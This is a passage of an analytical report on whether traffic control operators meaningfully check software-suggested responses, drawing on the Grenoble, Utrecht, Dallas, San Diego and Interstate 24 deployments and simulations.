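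Two of the five operators handled real incidents. One, involving a broken-down lorry, took 15 minutes to resolve, and the other, involving a motorbike, took six. The other three operators acted out a report of an object in the road during a quiet period.

### Where the operators looked

Each operator had five monitors within reach and two banks of camera images about five metres away. One monitor showed the incident log, a form that guides the operator through the response. Operators typically switched their gaze between displays about every five seconds, and they returned to the log more often than to almost anything else.

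Otherwise, their habits differed. One operator spent 24% of the time looking at a schematic map of the road network, while the other four spent 7% or less. One relied on the camera monitor on the desk and hardly used the panel of eight camera images across the room, which the others preferred. Nobody spent long on the wall of 16 fixed images, although one operator used it to see the motorbike.

With so few people, one person's habits can easily be mistaken for everyone's. In an early report on the same visit, Canudas de Wit and colleagues used a heat map of one operator's gaze to illustrate that attention went mostly to the log and the road map. The later analysis found that the road map was a minor source for four of the five operators. Those four could easily have missed a warning that appeared only on that map.

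Starke and colleagues see two opposite ways to respond to these differences. A control room could let operators work however suits them, or teach everyone a fixed pattern of looking, as air traffic control does with its trainees. Observing five people handle different incidents can't show which is better. Canudas de Wit and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limit of eye tracking, which is that a person can look at one thing while thinking about another.

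### Checking the incident and checking the response

The SPEEDD team used the recordings and conversations with staff to divide the operators' work into seven steps. Operators receive a report, establish what kind of incident it is, find it, judge its likely impact, start a response, check that drivers are complying, and close the log. They often worked on several steps at once and began choosing a response while still finding out what had happened. A suggestion could therefore reach them before they knew enough to judge it.

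The operators were well equipped to check the incident itself. In four of the six recorded sessions (one operator did two), they found it on the cameras and worked out its location from there. In the other two, they started with the map, then chose a camera to confirm the location.

Operators could use the cameras to check that the software had found a real obstacle, but judging whether its suggested response was the best one was harder. Cameras show the current queue, but a diversion or lane closure has to suit the traffic half an hour later. The researchers couldn't tell how operators got weather forecasts, and finding out the condition of the road surface might take a radio call to someone on the spot. They called the way operators predicted a response's effects "quite ad hoc". For example, closing a lane just before the rush hour causes far more congestion than closing it in mid-afternoon,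 and operators relied on experience to allow for this.

Morar also found that Grenoble's operators mostly reacted to problems after they appeared, partly because they had little data about what would happen next. The operators could only switch the ramp lights on or off, so their near-perfect laboratory scores didn't come from practice in setting metering rates.

Neither account of the visit reports how often operators accepted the response the control room's software suggested or chose another. A count from five or six incidents would have been too small to show much.

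The visit also provides little evidence about busy shifts, when checking is most likely to suffer. If a serious accident had happened, the researchers would have had to leave the room. Starke and colleagues cite a 1989 study of process control by Moray and Rotenberg, in which people dealing with one fault tended to concentrate on a single source of information and neglect other faults. If traffic operators do the same, they will check a suggestion about a second incident less than one about the first.

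### What control centres wanted from predictions

A European project called STEP (Short Term Prediction) looked at what traffic control centres wanted from software that forecasts traffic. Six national road administrations funded the project, which ran from 2011 to 2013. *User Requirements* (Finer, Tampere and Frederix, 2012) reports 15 responses to a survey in early 2012 and names 13 of the centres: seven British, three Dutch, two Belgian and one Italian. Centres in six other countries, including France and Germany, did not return the questionnaire.

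The survey asked which factors would influence a centre's decision to use traffic predictions. Not every centre answered each question.

| Factor | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the predictions | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful use and trials elsewhere | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of setting up | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Acceptance by staff | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| European standards | 2 | 6 | 6 |

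Most centres were optimistic about predictions, but only four of the 15 had experience with tools of this kind. The demand for evidence from elsewhere was therefore reasonable, but it becomes a problem if every centre waits for another to go first.

The centres also wanted the tool to need as little manual intervention as possible. A group of British users said they already lacked the staff to properly maintain SCOOT, a system that adjusts city traffic signals, and feared that another tool would take people away from it. This is a difficulty for open loop operation, which needs staff to approve each action. But the centres may have meant only that the tool should be easy to run, and the survey had no question about whether they would let software act without approval.

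Their answers also provide little evidence about ramp metering. Nine of the 15 centres said it didn't apply to them, and only two rated it as important. Many of the British respondents were city or county authorities, whose main concerns may differ from those of a motorway control room.

### A forecast that operators stopped using

STEP planned to test its forecasts in two countries, but the British trial never reached a control room. The Highways Agency, a predecessor of National Highways, was moving strategic work to a new national centre and developing its own predictions. Many of its staff were also busy with the 2012 Olympics. The project team then approached Traffic Wales, but couldn't get internal approval in time.

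The Dutch trial went ahead, and for five months staff in Utrecht could use the forecasts in their daily work. Their screen showed a map of current traffic beside an animation of the previous 40 minutes and the next 20. The team changed the software when staff asked, for instance by adding a graph that compared total queue length with the usual length at that time of day.

The *STEP Project Evaluation Report* (Finer, Van Vuren and colleagues, 2013) found that staff liked the screen but had stopped using it by the end of the trial. The main reason it gives is that the forecasts weren't good enough. The software handled a queue at a single bottleneck well, but Utrecht's queues often spill across junctions and affect one another. Staff considered only the first 15 minutes of a forecast adequate, whereas the project concluded that forecasts must be reasonably accurate for at least 20 minutes to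 support a decision.

By that standard, SPEEDD's three to four minutes of warning would be much too short for an operator to act on, though it may be enough for automatic ramp metering.

The forecast was sometimes hidden behind other windows because a new system of live camera images, introduced during the trial, took up space on the nine screens at each desk. The forecast also went offline while the developers prepared a new version.

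The control centre's managers said that staff would very likely still be using the tool if the forecasts had been good enough. Finer and colleagues conclude that only prediction quality needs to improve. This conclusion is convenient for Fileradar, which built the predictor and had an author on the report. It may be right, but poor forecasts and crowded screens occurred together, and a single trial can't separate their effects.

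Utrecht's staff checked the forecasts against the live data they were used to seeing, so the team had to spend considerable time reducing delays in the data. A forecast based on old data can look wrong even when the method is sound, and staff who notice the mismatch may stop trusting it.

Staff in the trial received no suggested actions to accept, modify or reject. But operators could stop looking at a decision-support system in the same way, and a log of their answers would then contain no overrides.

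Finer and colleagues recommend showing staff only forecasts at first, and adding advice once staff trust the forecasts. The Utrecht managers said that next time they would work with a few interested users instead of giving the tool to everyone. Enthusiasts would probably report faults sooner, but their willingness to use the tool would be a poor guide to whether their colleagues would use it.

### Is the operator the inconsistent part?

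CEDR, the Conference of European Directors of Roads, later commissioned a study of how control rooms respond to vehicles that stop in a live traffic lane. Parts of England's motorway network have radar that detects these vehicles. In the control room for eastern England, a detection sets off an alarm and the software identifies the nearest cameras. A roadside sign warns drivers automatically, but an operator checks the camera before closing the lane.

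James, Sharpe and Cornwell (2021), in *Response Current Practices*, predict that as this technology advances, the human interface is "likely to become the most inconsistent component in the system". They offer little support for this, citing only two articles from a 2016 issue of the trade magazine *Smart Highways*. In one, Ian Patey and Lucy Wickham describe people as the least consistent and reliable part of a road system and suggest depending on them less. James and colleagues note in their list of sources that this suggestion is "not backed up by evidence". The other article, by Mark Pleydell, is mainly about ageing equipment whose purpose staff no longer understand.

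James and colleagues planned to observe a control room, but pandemic restrictions prevented it, so they interviewed representatives of the road authorities in Austria, England, the Netherlands and Scotland. The interviewees described detailed procedures that left operators little freedom. When the researchers presented four imaginary incidents to operators from eastern England, the operators gave almost the same list of steps each time.

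This isn't strong evidence of consistency either, because people may well describe the official procedure when an outsider asks about their work, and nobody checked the answers against what operators did on shift. The report also mentions that Dutch operators make individual decisions about measures such as lane closures.

Consistency is also the wrong test for an override, since an operator is sometimes right to depart from the standard plan.

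### Alarms that look false

The interviews and earlier studies are more useful for understanding why operators come to distrust automated output. James and colleagues warn that operators disengage from a detection system that raises too many false alarms. They draw partly on a 2016 evaluation of the English radar by the consultancy IBI Group. IBI Group recommended leaving out emergency refuge areas, where an alarm about a stopped vehicle seldom requires action, and silencing another system's routine alarms, which annoyed and distracted operators.

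IBI Group also found that operators' estimates of the share of stopped vehicles the radar detected differed from the recorded share. It saw this as a possible training need. Another possible explanation is that some drivers stop for a few seconds and move off before anyone finds them on a camera. The alarm was correct, but it looks false to an operator who sees an empty lane. Operators who see this often could reasonably conclude that the system is less reliable than it is, and start ignoring alarms they should check.

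In Grenoble, the repeated alerts had a different cause. They were about a maintenance vehicle that was there and that the operators already knew about. Checking the camera every time would have wasted effort on a busy shift, but an operator who gets used to dismissing alerts from one location could miss a new obstacle there. The English software lets operators suppress alarms from a chosen stretch of road so they don't have to dismiss each one. This carries the same risk if nobody removes the setting when the work is finished.

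Too much trust is also a danger. James and colleagues cite a warning from PRIMA, an earlier CEDR project, about both false alarms and operators relying too heavily on detection systems. To distinguish these problems, researchers who survey operators about their trust in a system must also measure how often the system is right.

James and colleagues also describe the work of Rachel Gordon, who observed highway control rooms and argued that researchers should study the events that operators prevent from becoming incidents. Such events are easy to miss in official records. For example, if an operator rejects a diversion and no jam forms in town, there may be no incident to log. A researcher in the room could note the rejection and ask the operator why, but would still not know how the diversion would have affected traffic.

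## Field use where operators approve each suggestion

Dallas and San Diego have used software that suggests whole response plans for staff to approve. A US federal programme that began in 2006 chose the two cities to demonstrate integrated corridor management, in which the agencies responsible for a motorway, the streets beside it and the local trains and buses run them as one network. Both systems went live in 2013. They are the closest thing to a field test of open loop operation for response plans, although San Diego relaxed its approval rule in the month its system officially began operating.

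### Dallas: choosing from 400 agreed plans

The Dallas system covers about 28 miles of the US-75 motorway, from the city centre north to Plano. *Dallas Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Project* (Miller, Bouattoura and colleagues, 2015) reports that the main lanes carry more than 330,000 vehicles a day. Drivers can instead use the frontage roads (local roads alongside the motorway), a parallel main road called Greenville Avenue, or a light-rail line.

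Staff from the agencies wrote the software's plans. They divided the motorway into segments and wrote up to four plans for each segment and direction, with separate versions for different times of day where the traffic signals needed them. They had written and approved more than 400 plans by January 2014. Each plan lists the signs to switch on and their messages, the signals to retime, the cameras to watch and the station car parks with room for more cars.

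When an incident occurs, the software compares current traffic with a table of rules:

| Plan | Lanes affected | Motorway queue | Frontage road speed | Greenville Avenue speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short diversion to the frontage road | 1 or more | 0.5 to 1 mile | Over 20 mph | Not considered |
| Long diversion to the frontage road | 1 or more | 1 mile or more | Over 20 mph | Not considered |
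| Diversion to the frontage road and Greenville Avenue | 2 or more | 1 mile or more | Under 20 mph | Over 20 mph |
| The same diversion, plus public transport | 2 or more | 4 miles or more | Under 20 mph | Under 20 mph |

All four plans also require a motorway speed below 30 mph. The last plan has one version for when the car parks and trains are less than 85% full and another for when they are fuller.

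Suppose a crash blocks one northbound lane at 4:40 pm. Traffic behind it slows to 22 mph, the queue reaches 0.7 miles and the frontage road is moving at 28 mph. These figures match the first row, so the software suggests a short diversion. By 4:50 the queue is 1.4 miles long, and the software suggests the long diversion. The diverted cars then slow the frontage road to 17 mph, and the police close a second lane. Greenville Avenue is still moving at 26 mph, so the software suggests using it too.

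If Greenville Avenue then slows to 18 mph while the queue is 2.5 miles long, no row fits, because the third plan requires faster traffic on Greenville Avenue and the fourth requires a longer queue. Traffic has got worse, but the software has no new plan to suggest, and the current plan still sends drivers to a road that has filled up. An operator has to notice this without a prompt.

The software can also simulate up to three candidate plans, at about two minutes each, and predict traffic 30 minutes ahead with and without them. The Dallas team added this prediction to live operation only after the full launch in October 2013. Its acceptance test in March 2013 had shown that the model received data and returned a result, but not that the result was accurate.

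### Two rounds of approval in Dallas

*Operations and Maintenance Plan for the US-75 ICM* (Roberts, Miller and Oberlander, 2014) describes how staff were meant to handle a suggested plan. It goes first to a coordinator employed by Dallas Area Rapid Transit, the public transport agency that led the project. The coordinator receives an alarm on screen, by text and by email, with a link to the plan, and quickly checks for anything that would make it unsuitable, such as roadworks, a special event or bad weather. The rules did not account for weather, so the coordinator could take it into consideration. If the coordinator rejects the plan, the software looks for another that fits the rules.

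If the coordinator approves the plan, every agency with a part in it gets an alarm and answers "accept", "reject" or "snooze". An agency can accept but mention a limitation, such as a broken sign. If it rejects or snoozes, it has to explain why. The coordinator phones any agency that doesn't answer and, if an agency can't take part, decides whether the plan would work without it. The coordinator then confirms the decision, and each agency carries out its part. Even the new signal timings take effect only after a city operator gives the command.

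This is open loop operation in the strictest sense. The coordinator approves, the agencies reply, the coordinator confirms and the agencies act. If each step took three minutes, the plan would start after 12 minutes. By then, the crash in the example had already moved from the first row of the table to the second.

The design would also produce an unusually good log, because it separates refusals from postponements and records a reason for each. However, Miller and colleagues did not publish the operators' answers or reasons.

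### What Dallas counted

Miller and colleagues give monthly counts for October 2013 to December 2014, except for October 2014, when the state transport department was replacing its traffic software. Over those 14 months, 1,527 events occurred during operating hours (6 am to 6 pm), and the software recommended a plan 319 times, or for about one event in five.

Staff could not act on most of those recommendations. Of the 301 that Miller and colleagues classify, 55 were "implementable" and 246 were "information only". They don't define the terms, but they say the agencies had activated only some of the strategies, as the new signal timings were introduced. The signals probably weren't ready for the information-only plans. Staff therefore had about one plan a week that they could carry out.

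There is no count of how many of the 55 plans the coordinator or the agencies approved, rejected or left unanswered, and no record of how long approval took. Even with a complete count, 55 plans would be too few to measure how well anyone catches mistakes, because if 95% of them were right, only about three would have been wrong. If staff had refused none of the 55, the true refusal rate could still have been as high as 5%.

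Miller and colleagues conclude that the system performed well, gave operators a better picture of the corridor and improved coordination as people got used to it. They don't support this with before-and-after traffic measurements.

### San Diego: comparing each plan with doing nothing

The San Diego system covers about 20 miles of Interstate 15. Its software assembles plans from parts such as a signal timing, a metering rate and a sign message. The Federal Highway Administration's overview, *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program*, reports well over a million possible combinations, but the software considered only a much smaller set.

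*San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System* (Dion and Skabardonis, 2015) describes software that compares traffic with what is normal for that day and time. If the difference is large enough, the software creates an event for an operator to confirm. It then checks which signs, signals and ramp meters are available and decides how strong the response should be. A minor incident in light traffic might lead only to a slightly higher metering rate, while a major one at rush hour could put a detour on the motorway signs.

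A simulation then predicts the next hour under each plan and under no plan at all. The score is the percentage of delay that the plan would remove:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{D_0 - D_{\text{plan}}}{D_0}$$

Here $D_0$ is the total delay to travellers, in person-hours, if nobody acts, and $D_{\text{plan}}$ is the delay with the plan. Counting people instead of vehicles gives a full bus more weight than a car with one occupant.

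In one example, an incident was expected to block four northbound lanes for three hours. The software produced five plans. The best would have cut delay by 0.29%, while two others would have increased it by 5.20% and 3.87%. Doing nothing was therefore nearly as good as the best plan.

Operators noticed that the scores were small. Dion and Skabardonis write that when the score covered the whole corridor, operators often thought a recommended plan would make little difference and disregarded it. The project team responded by changing the score to count only roads near the incident and others where the plan would noticeably change conditions.

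This can make a plan look much better without changing its effect. A plan that saves 50 person-hours scores 0.5 when measured against 10,000 person-hours of total delay in the corridor, but 10 when measured against 500 person-hours of delay on the roads near the incident. The team had a sound reason for the change, because tiny scores made plans hard to compare. But if operators then approved more plans, the reason could have been the larger scores rather than better plans.

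The scores also contained errors. The team corrected a bug in the calculation in April 2014, and in November it found that the system mishandled low traffic counts downstream of an incident. The counts were right, because few cars get past a blocked road, but the system treated them as sensor faults and used historical figures instead, which made scores swing suddenly. An operator who distrusted a score that summer might have been right to, even without knowing about the fault.

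### Who could stop a plan in San Diego

Each agency whose equipment was part of a plan had to approve it, and a single refusal was enough to reject the plan or put it on hold. For example, if four agencies each approved 95% of plans and decided independently, only 81% of plans would get through. That share would be higher if the agencies tended to object to the same plans.

The agencies could choose whether a failure to answer in time counted as a refusal ("deny on timeout") or as consent ("approve on timeout"). Dion and Skabardonis give five minutes as an example of the time allowed. The agencies could also let the system use a piece of equipment without asking.

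The project started with "deny on timeout" so that every operator would have to review the suggestions. Under this setting, a long phone call at one agency could block a plan that everyone else wanted. In March 2014, when operations officially began, the project switched to "approve on timeout", which meant a plan could go ahead without anyone having looked at it. The switch moved San Diego from open loop operation to the hybrid in which an action becomes automatic after a time limit.

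The activation schedule also provided for fully automatic approval in its later phases. Dion and Skabardonis conclude that changes to ramp metering and signal timings should ideally be automatic, while sign messages generally need an operator's approval. SPEEDD divided these decisions in the same way.

San Diego has no published approval times either, but one software setting gives an idea of the delay. The software kept each plan running for a minimum period, meant to allow time to evaluate a new plan, request approval and receive confirmation. In late 2014 the team raised this period from 15 to 22 minutes. In a simulation from before the launch, retiming the signals 45 minutes after a crash instead of 15 halved the benefit, so slow approval could make a good plan much less effective.

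In May and June 2013, the project also had a chance to study operators' decisions without any risk to traffic. Operators received real notifications and authorised the commands in them, but the system didn't send those commands to the road, so that operators could get used to the job. A count of their answers, alongside the predicted effect of each plan, would have shown which suggestions they refused before their refusals had any consequences.

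### Why so few plans went ahead

San Diego carried out very few plans, which Dion and Skabardonis attribute mainly to a minimum score rather than to the operators. At first, a plan needed a predicted 25% reduction in delay. The team lowered this to 18% and then 8% in May 2014, to 7% in March 2015 and to 6% in May 2015. Most plans scored between −5 and +5, so even the lowest threshold excluded them.

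Dion and Skabardonis give figures for ten sample periods of one or two weeks between August 2014 and June 2015. In these periods, the software started planning a response to 335 events and ran 2,115 simulations of plans and of doing nothing. Their summary doesn't include how many plans the agencies approved, declined or let expire.

The threshold was a kind of human override, set in advance and applied to every plan. Some team members strongly resisted setting it below 6% because they feared that frequent responses would disrupt normal operation. Their caution may have been wise, given the errors in the scores, but this single judgement covered hundreds of cases, and nobody tested it by carrying out some of the plans that scored just below the threshold.

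The corridor may have been another reason. During major incidents, the authorities opened its toll lanes to everyone for free, which probably made detours through nearby streets less useful. Many drivers wouldn't have taken detours anyway. In a survey of 4,480 regular users before the launch, 56% of morning travellers and 53% of afternoon travellers said they would stay on the motorway even if an incident or roadworks had badly congested it.

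In *Integrated Corridor Management Initiative*, Lee and Pack (2012) planned to check the accuracy of the predictions, the speed of the software and the quality of its responses, and to survey the operators. By June 2015 the traffic and safety studies were unfinished, and the results of the operator survey, sent out a year earlier, had not appeared.

A later case study, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego* (2021), confirms that the system was not used daily and had few activations during the evaluation period. It reports that managers found the system very helpful for major crashes, sporting events and bad weather, but took time to trust the software. The shorter and more reliable travel times it reports come from modelling. An effect on actual traffic would have been hard to detect with so few activations.

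### Building the agencies' objections into the rules

An operator can refuse a plan because it breaks a rule that isn't in the software. Agencies can prevent many of these refusals by agreeing on the rules beforehand and adding them to the software. US traffic managers call these "business rules".

The Federal Highway Administration's *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management* gives the example of a minor incident on a main highway. Without business rules, the software may suggest diverting traffic to the frontage roads regardless of whether they have room or who controls them. With the rules, it suggests frontage roads in an order of preference supplied by the local agency. It may also show the operator whom to contact about signal timings, police help or messages to the media.

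San Diego had a rule similar to the school example at the start of this report, because the agencies were worried about sending traffic past schools at the beginning and end of the school day. In July 2014 the team changed the settings to allow detours on those routes during the summer holidays, so operators did not have to remember when the rule applied.

An agreement can also permit actions that staff would once have refused. Before the Dallas project, signal timings on the frontage roads stayed the same during major motorway incidents because changing them was expected to harm local traffic. Once the cities had agreed on timings for particular locations, plans could include them.

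Adding good rules to the software can make operator approval less useful. Suppose that 20 out of 100 suggestions are wrong, 15 of them because they break a known rule on schools or lorries. Operators correct 60% of wrong suggestions and wrongly change 4% of right ones. Without the rules, they raise the share of right actions from 80% to about 89%. With the rules, the software avoids those 15 mistakes and is right 95% of the time on its own. The same operators would then lower the share to about 94%, which is still higher than the 89% they reached without the rules.

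Operators might correct a larger share of the five remaining mistakes, since some would involve events they hear about by phone. If they corrected 90% of them, approval would still help slightly, and nearly 96% of decisions would be right.

Rules can also do harm, because operators can't approve a plan that the software has filtered out. If nobody had updated San Diego's school rule, the software would have left out a good detour all summer.

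Leaving the rules out causes a longer-term problem. In its chapter on the two demonstrations, the Federal Highway Administration warns that a coordinator who keeps receiving plans that are unrealistic under the agencies' agreements will rely less on the software in future. That coordinator may then reject good plans as well, which raises the false override rate.

### Why operators rarely declined

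According to the Federal Highway Administration's overview, declines "don't happen very often", but it gives no figure. Its examples of why an operator might decline are a burst water main, a disruption to school drop-off or pick-up, and a local outage. These are good reasons, and each involves something the operator knows and the software probably doesn't.

Operators would rarely decline plans if nearly all of them were good. But neither city published the results of individual plans, and in San Diego's simulation, most of the city's plans raised or lowered delay by less than 5%. If operators saw only the plans that passed the threshold, they were at least judging the most promising ones.

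Agreement in advance is a more convincing explanation. When a Dallas agency received an alarm, it had already approved that plan, including the signal timings and sign wording, so it would normally refuse only if something had changed since then. San Diego's agencies had also decided beforehand which equipment the software could use and for what kinds of event.

Approvals given without checking would look the same in the counts as approvals given after review. After March 2014, a San Diego operator who never opened a suggestion was recorded as agreeing to it, or at least was not counted as declining it. Dallas required operators to answer, but they had little reason to look closely at a plan that their own agency and the coordinator had already approved.

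The word "decline" may also leave out some refusals. San Diego's operators often ignored plans with low scores. When silence still counted as a refusal, they could block a plan by not responding, without declining it.

Agreement in advance and the timeout setting are enough to explain why operators rarely declined plans. The rarity of declines is therefore almost no evidence about the quality of the plans, and it doesn't show that operators were careless. Better records could distinguish between these explanations. Dallas sent each operator a link to the plan, so its server could have recorded whether anyone opened the link and how long they took to answer. Those records could reveal approvals given without reading the plan, such as a 12-part plan accepted after four seconds.

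A drill would provide stronger evidence. Before the full launch of its system, Dallas had operators use it to respond to a typical incident, and changed the screens based on their comments. The same drill with a deliberate mistake in the plan, such as a diversion onto a closed road, would measure the correction rate directly. It would also show whether an override was right, which a log can't do.

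### Later corridors

Caltrans, California's transport department, drew on San Diego's experience for Connected Corridors, a programme that aims to bring similar systems to the rest of California. Its pilot covers 22 miles of Interstate 210 near Los Angeles, from Pasadena to La Verne. This corridor was one of 13 that received federal grants in 2015 to plan and design such systems. The U.S. Department of Transportation's case study, last updated in November 2025, mentions Connected Corridors and projects in Iowa and Tennessee but includes no acceptance figures for any of them.

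Tennessee has come closest to making acceptance a formal measure, with its goal that operators modify or ignore few suggestions. If it used a setting like San Diego's "approve on timeout", unanswered suggestions could count as accepted, and the project would meet the part of that goal about ignored suggestions even if operators were no more attentive.

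## Simulations and road trials of control without approval

An operator's approval is worth having only if traffic does better with it than when the software acts alone. Researchers have estimated the benefit of automatic control in simulators and, for speed limits, on a real motorway, but they have almost never included an operator in the comparison.

### Ramp metering in the SPEEDD simulation

In the five-week simulation of the Grenoble South Ring by Kibangou and colleagues, metering five ramps separately cut total time spent by 9.9%. When the software could also hold cars at ramps further upstream, the saving rose to 13.6%.

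Total time spent includes the time that drivers would need on an empty road, which no ramp meter can reduce. Kibangou and colleagues therefore also calculated the savings as a share of the time lost in jams and ramp queues:

$$\text{share of lost time saved} = \frac{T_0 - T_m}{T_0 - T_f}$$

Here $T_0$ is the total travel time without metering, $T_m$ is the total with metering, and $T_f$ is what the total would be if every car always drove at free-flow speed. Measured this way, separate metering saved 25.2% and coordinated metering saved 34.6%. The two sets of percentages describe the same savings, and together they imply that about 39% of travel time on the unmetered road was delay.

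The simulation had no operator, so every metering rate took effect at once, without anyone changing it for better or worse. Kibangou and colleagues also assumed that each ramp had been extended to hold 50 cars. On shorter ramps, the software would have to release cars sooner to keep queues off local streets, so it would probably save less. The savings tended to be largest on the busiest days, and there were none on days with little congestion.

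The forecasts may not have contributed much to the 13.6%. In the simulation, a ramp could get help from the next one upstream once its queue reached 20% of its capacity, or just ten cars, even if the software had not forecast a jam. The result is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were useful, or that an operator would benefit from checking them.

In a hybrid loop where only holding cars upstream needs approval, a slow operator could reduce the saving from 13.6% to as little as 9.9%. If the operator never answers, the road falls back to separate metering and loses 3.7 percentage points, or about 27% of the total saving. In an open loop, the road loses the entire saving if the operator never answers.

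### Corridor simulations for Dallas and San Diego

The evaluators of the Dallas and San Diego systems also relied on simulation. According to the FHWA, they didn't compare real traffic before and after because the systems had activated too few plans and there weren't enough comparable incidents. Other road projects in both regions, including some that added capacity, would also have made a comparison harder.

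Alexiadis and Chu (2016), in *Integrated Corridor Management Analysis, Modeling, and Simulation for the U.S.-75 Corridor*, selected eight real incidents in Dallas from 2014, each representing a common type of day. They simulated each one with and without the system. The results are in person-hours, the travel times of everyone in the corridor added together:

| Direction and time | What the system did | Share of such periods | Change in person-hours |
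|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound, afternoon peak | Information only | 9.5% | −25 |
| Northbound, afternoon peak | Signals and signs, frontage road | 20.0% | −101 |
| Northbound, afternoon peak | Signals and signs, frontage road and Greenville Avenue | 31.4% | −56 |
| Northbound, afternoon peak | Information only | 13.3% | −6 |
| Southbound, morning peak | Signals and signs, frontage road | 23.7% | −262 |
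| Southbound, morning peak | Signals only, frontage road | 32.3% | +101 |
| Southbound, afternoon | Signals and signs, frontage road | 28.8% | +1,546 |
| Northbound, morning | Information only | 11.3% | +130 |

Even the largest saving, 262 person-hours, is only about 0.3% of all travel time in the corridor during those four hours. Alexiadis and Chu weighted the results by how often each type of day occurs and estimated an annual saving of 22,004 person-hours, which is less than a third of the travel time in the corridor during a single afternoon peak.

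The annual figure also covers only the two peak directions, the first six rows of the table. Weighting the last two rows the same way would add about 115,000 person-hours of travel a year and turn the saving into a net loss of about 93,000. Nearly all of that loss comes from one simulated afternoon, so it is only as reliable as that simulation. Alexiadis and Chu suggest that the model's simplified traffic signals may have distorted the results. They also point out that the response plans dated from 2011 and 2012 and nobody had updated them as traffic grew.

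If the model is accurate for that afternoon, an operator could have prevented much of the loss by rejecting the plan. But the simulation can't show whether operators tended to reject harmful plans, because Alexiadis and Chu chose incidents for which the system had issued a plan and did not simulate a separate set of rejected plans.

They do report how often such rejections happened, which the Dallas team's monthly counts leave out. Between December 2013 and December 2014, the software issued 200 plans, 35 of them implementable and 165 for information only. The coordinator chose not to implement a recommended plan 40 times. It isn't clear whether these 40 are among the 200. If they are, the coordinator turned down one plan in five, and if they aren't, one in six. Both rates are higher than the Federal Highway Administration's remark that declines were rare would suggest.

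The evaluators had a calibrated model of the corridor, so they could have simulated the rejected plan in each of those 40 cases and compared the result with what actually happened. The model's errors would have affected the comparison, but this would still have been the most direct test of overrides in any corridor system.

The Dallas simulation doesn't measure control without approval either. Alexiadis and Chu used operating records to set the time between detecting an incident and starting the plan, so the simulated plans started about as late as the real ones. Simulating the same incidents with each plan starting immediately would have shown how waiting for approval affected traffic.

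In San Diego, the evaluators' assumptions about response times favoured the system. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ICM AMS Post-Deployment Analysis Plan for the San Diego I–15 Corridor* assumes that all agencies learn of an incident within 5 minutes with the system and within 30 to 60 minutes without it. It also assumes that, without the system, drivers wait an average of 10 minutes to hear about the incident.

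An automatic email could notify the agencies just as quickly whether or not anyone had to approve the response plan. The simulated system also included coordinated ramp metering, better travel information, new signal timings and signs for alternative routes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Agencies that manage multimodal transportation corridors can use AMS methodology* (2018). The department reports that the benefits easily exceeded the costs, but this result is for the whole package, so it can't show how much the suggestions or the operators' decisions contributed.

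### What waiting for approval costs

The San Diego simulation from before the launch comes closest to measuring how much benefit is lost by waiting. In it, retiming the signals 45 minutes after a crash instead of 15 halved the benefit. If the benefit falls evenly over those 30 minutes, each minute of waiting removes about 1.7% of the benefit available at 15 minutes.

The table below applies that rate to several approval times and compares them with SPEEDD's three to four minutes of warning. It is an illustration, not a study result. Ten seconds is roughly the median decision time on the faster screen in Morar's laboratory experiment. Five minutes is the time limit given as an example for San Diego's agencies, and 12 minutes is what Dallas would need if each of its four steps took three minutes.

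| Approval time | Distance at which an upstream ramp can still help in time | Loss of a response plan's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.3 to 5.8 km | Less than 1% |
| 1 minute | 3 to 4.5 km | About 2% |
| 5 minutes | None | About 8% |
| 12 minutes | None | About 20% |

A five-minute approval time is therefore acceptable for a response plan but too long for a ramp meter that has to act before a jam forms. A plan that would save 500 person-hours saves about 40 fewer if it waits five minutes. If one plan in ten is harmful and the operator always catches it, the delay to the nine good plans loses about 360 person-hours, so approval is worthwhile only if the harmful plan would have caused a greater loss. This assumes that the operator never rejects a good plan.

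The real loss from waiting probably builds up faster early on, while the queue is growing quickly, and very little once the road has reopened.

These simulations could include an operator who takes a realistic time to answer and makes mistakes at rates taken from experiments like Morar's. Researchers could then run each incident with no action, with immediate action and with approval to separate the value of the software from the effect of the operator.

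Such a simulation would probably underrate the operator, however, because it would miss the same things as a replay of recorded traffic. It could estimate the harm from waiting fairly well, but it would have difficulty measuring what people notice that the software doesn't.

### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

The Tennessee system has set speed limits on a real motorway without an operator approving each one. It controls the limits on 67 gantries, the structures that carry signs over the road, and can change each limit every 30 seconds. An operator who had to approve every change would make up to 134 decisions a minute.

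*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning…* describes a learned program that sets the speed limit at each gantry to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It bases each choice on the speed and occupancy measured at two nearby sensors and the limit it has just chosen for the next gantry down the road. The researchers trained it in a traffic simulator and ran it on live data for about two months before it took control of the signs in March 2024. They call those two months an open-loop test, meaning that the program had no effect on traffic. The term does not mean that an operator approved its choices.

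Fixed rules restrict what the learned program can post:

- Limits may fall by no more than 10 mph from one gantry to the next. If one gantry shows 30, the one before it can show at most 40.
- If the program picks one of the extreme limits, 30 or 70, a rule can replace it with one closer to the actual speed of traffic.
- No gantry may exceed the maximum for its stretch of road.
- A single gantry may not show a higher limit than both its neighbours. In a sequence of 30, 60 and 50, the rule lowers the 60 to 50.

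The first of these rules removes forbidden options before the program chooses. The other three correct its choice afterwards, which makes them a kind of automatic override.

The researchers counted about 34 million decisions in the first six months. The gantries displayed the program's choice unchanged in 81% of cases westbound and 87% eastbound. Most of the corrections were on a few gantries with a permanently lower maximum speed, which the program had not been trained for. Without those gantries, the shares rise to about 98% in both directions.

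That 98% is an average over the whole day, most of which is easy. In peak hours, the share fell to 93% westbound and 86.5% eastbound, so the rules corrected more than one in eight eastbound decisions. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), an earlier paper on the project, concludes that the rules are needed but run only a small portion of the time. That is true overall, but they correct decisions more often in heavy traffic.

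Operators can intervene by setting a lower maximum speed limit for a stretch of road, for example during roadworks. The software still chooses limits below that maximum, which is hybrid operation within limits. The researchers don't report how often operators did this. On the gantries with the normal 70 mph maximum, the rule that enforces maximum limits made no corrections. Either operators rarely set a lower maximum there, or the analysis left out the gantries where they did.

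#### Speed and accuracy of the warnings

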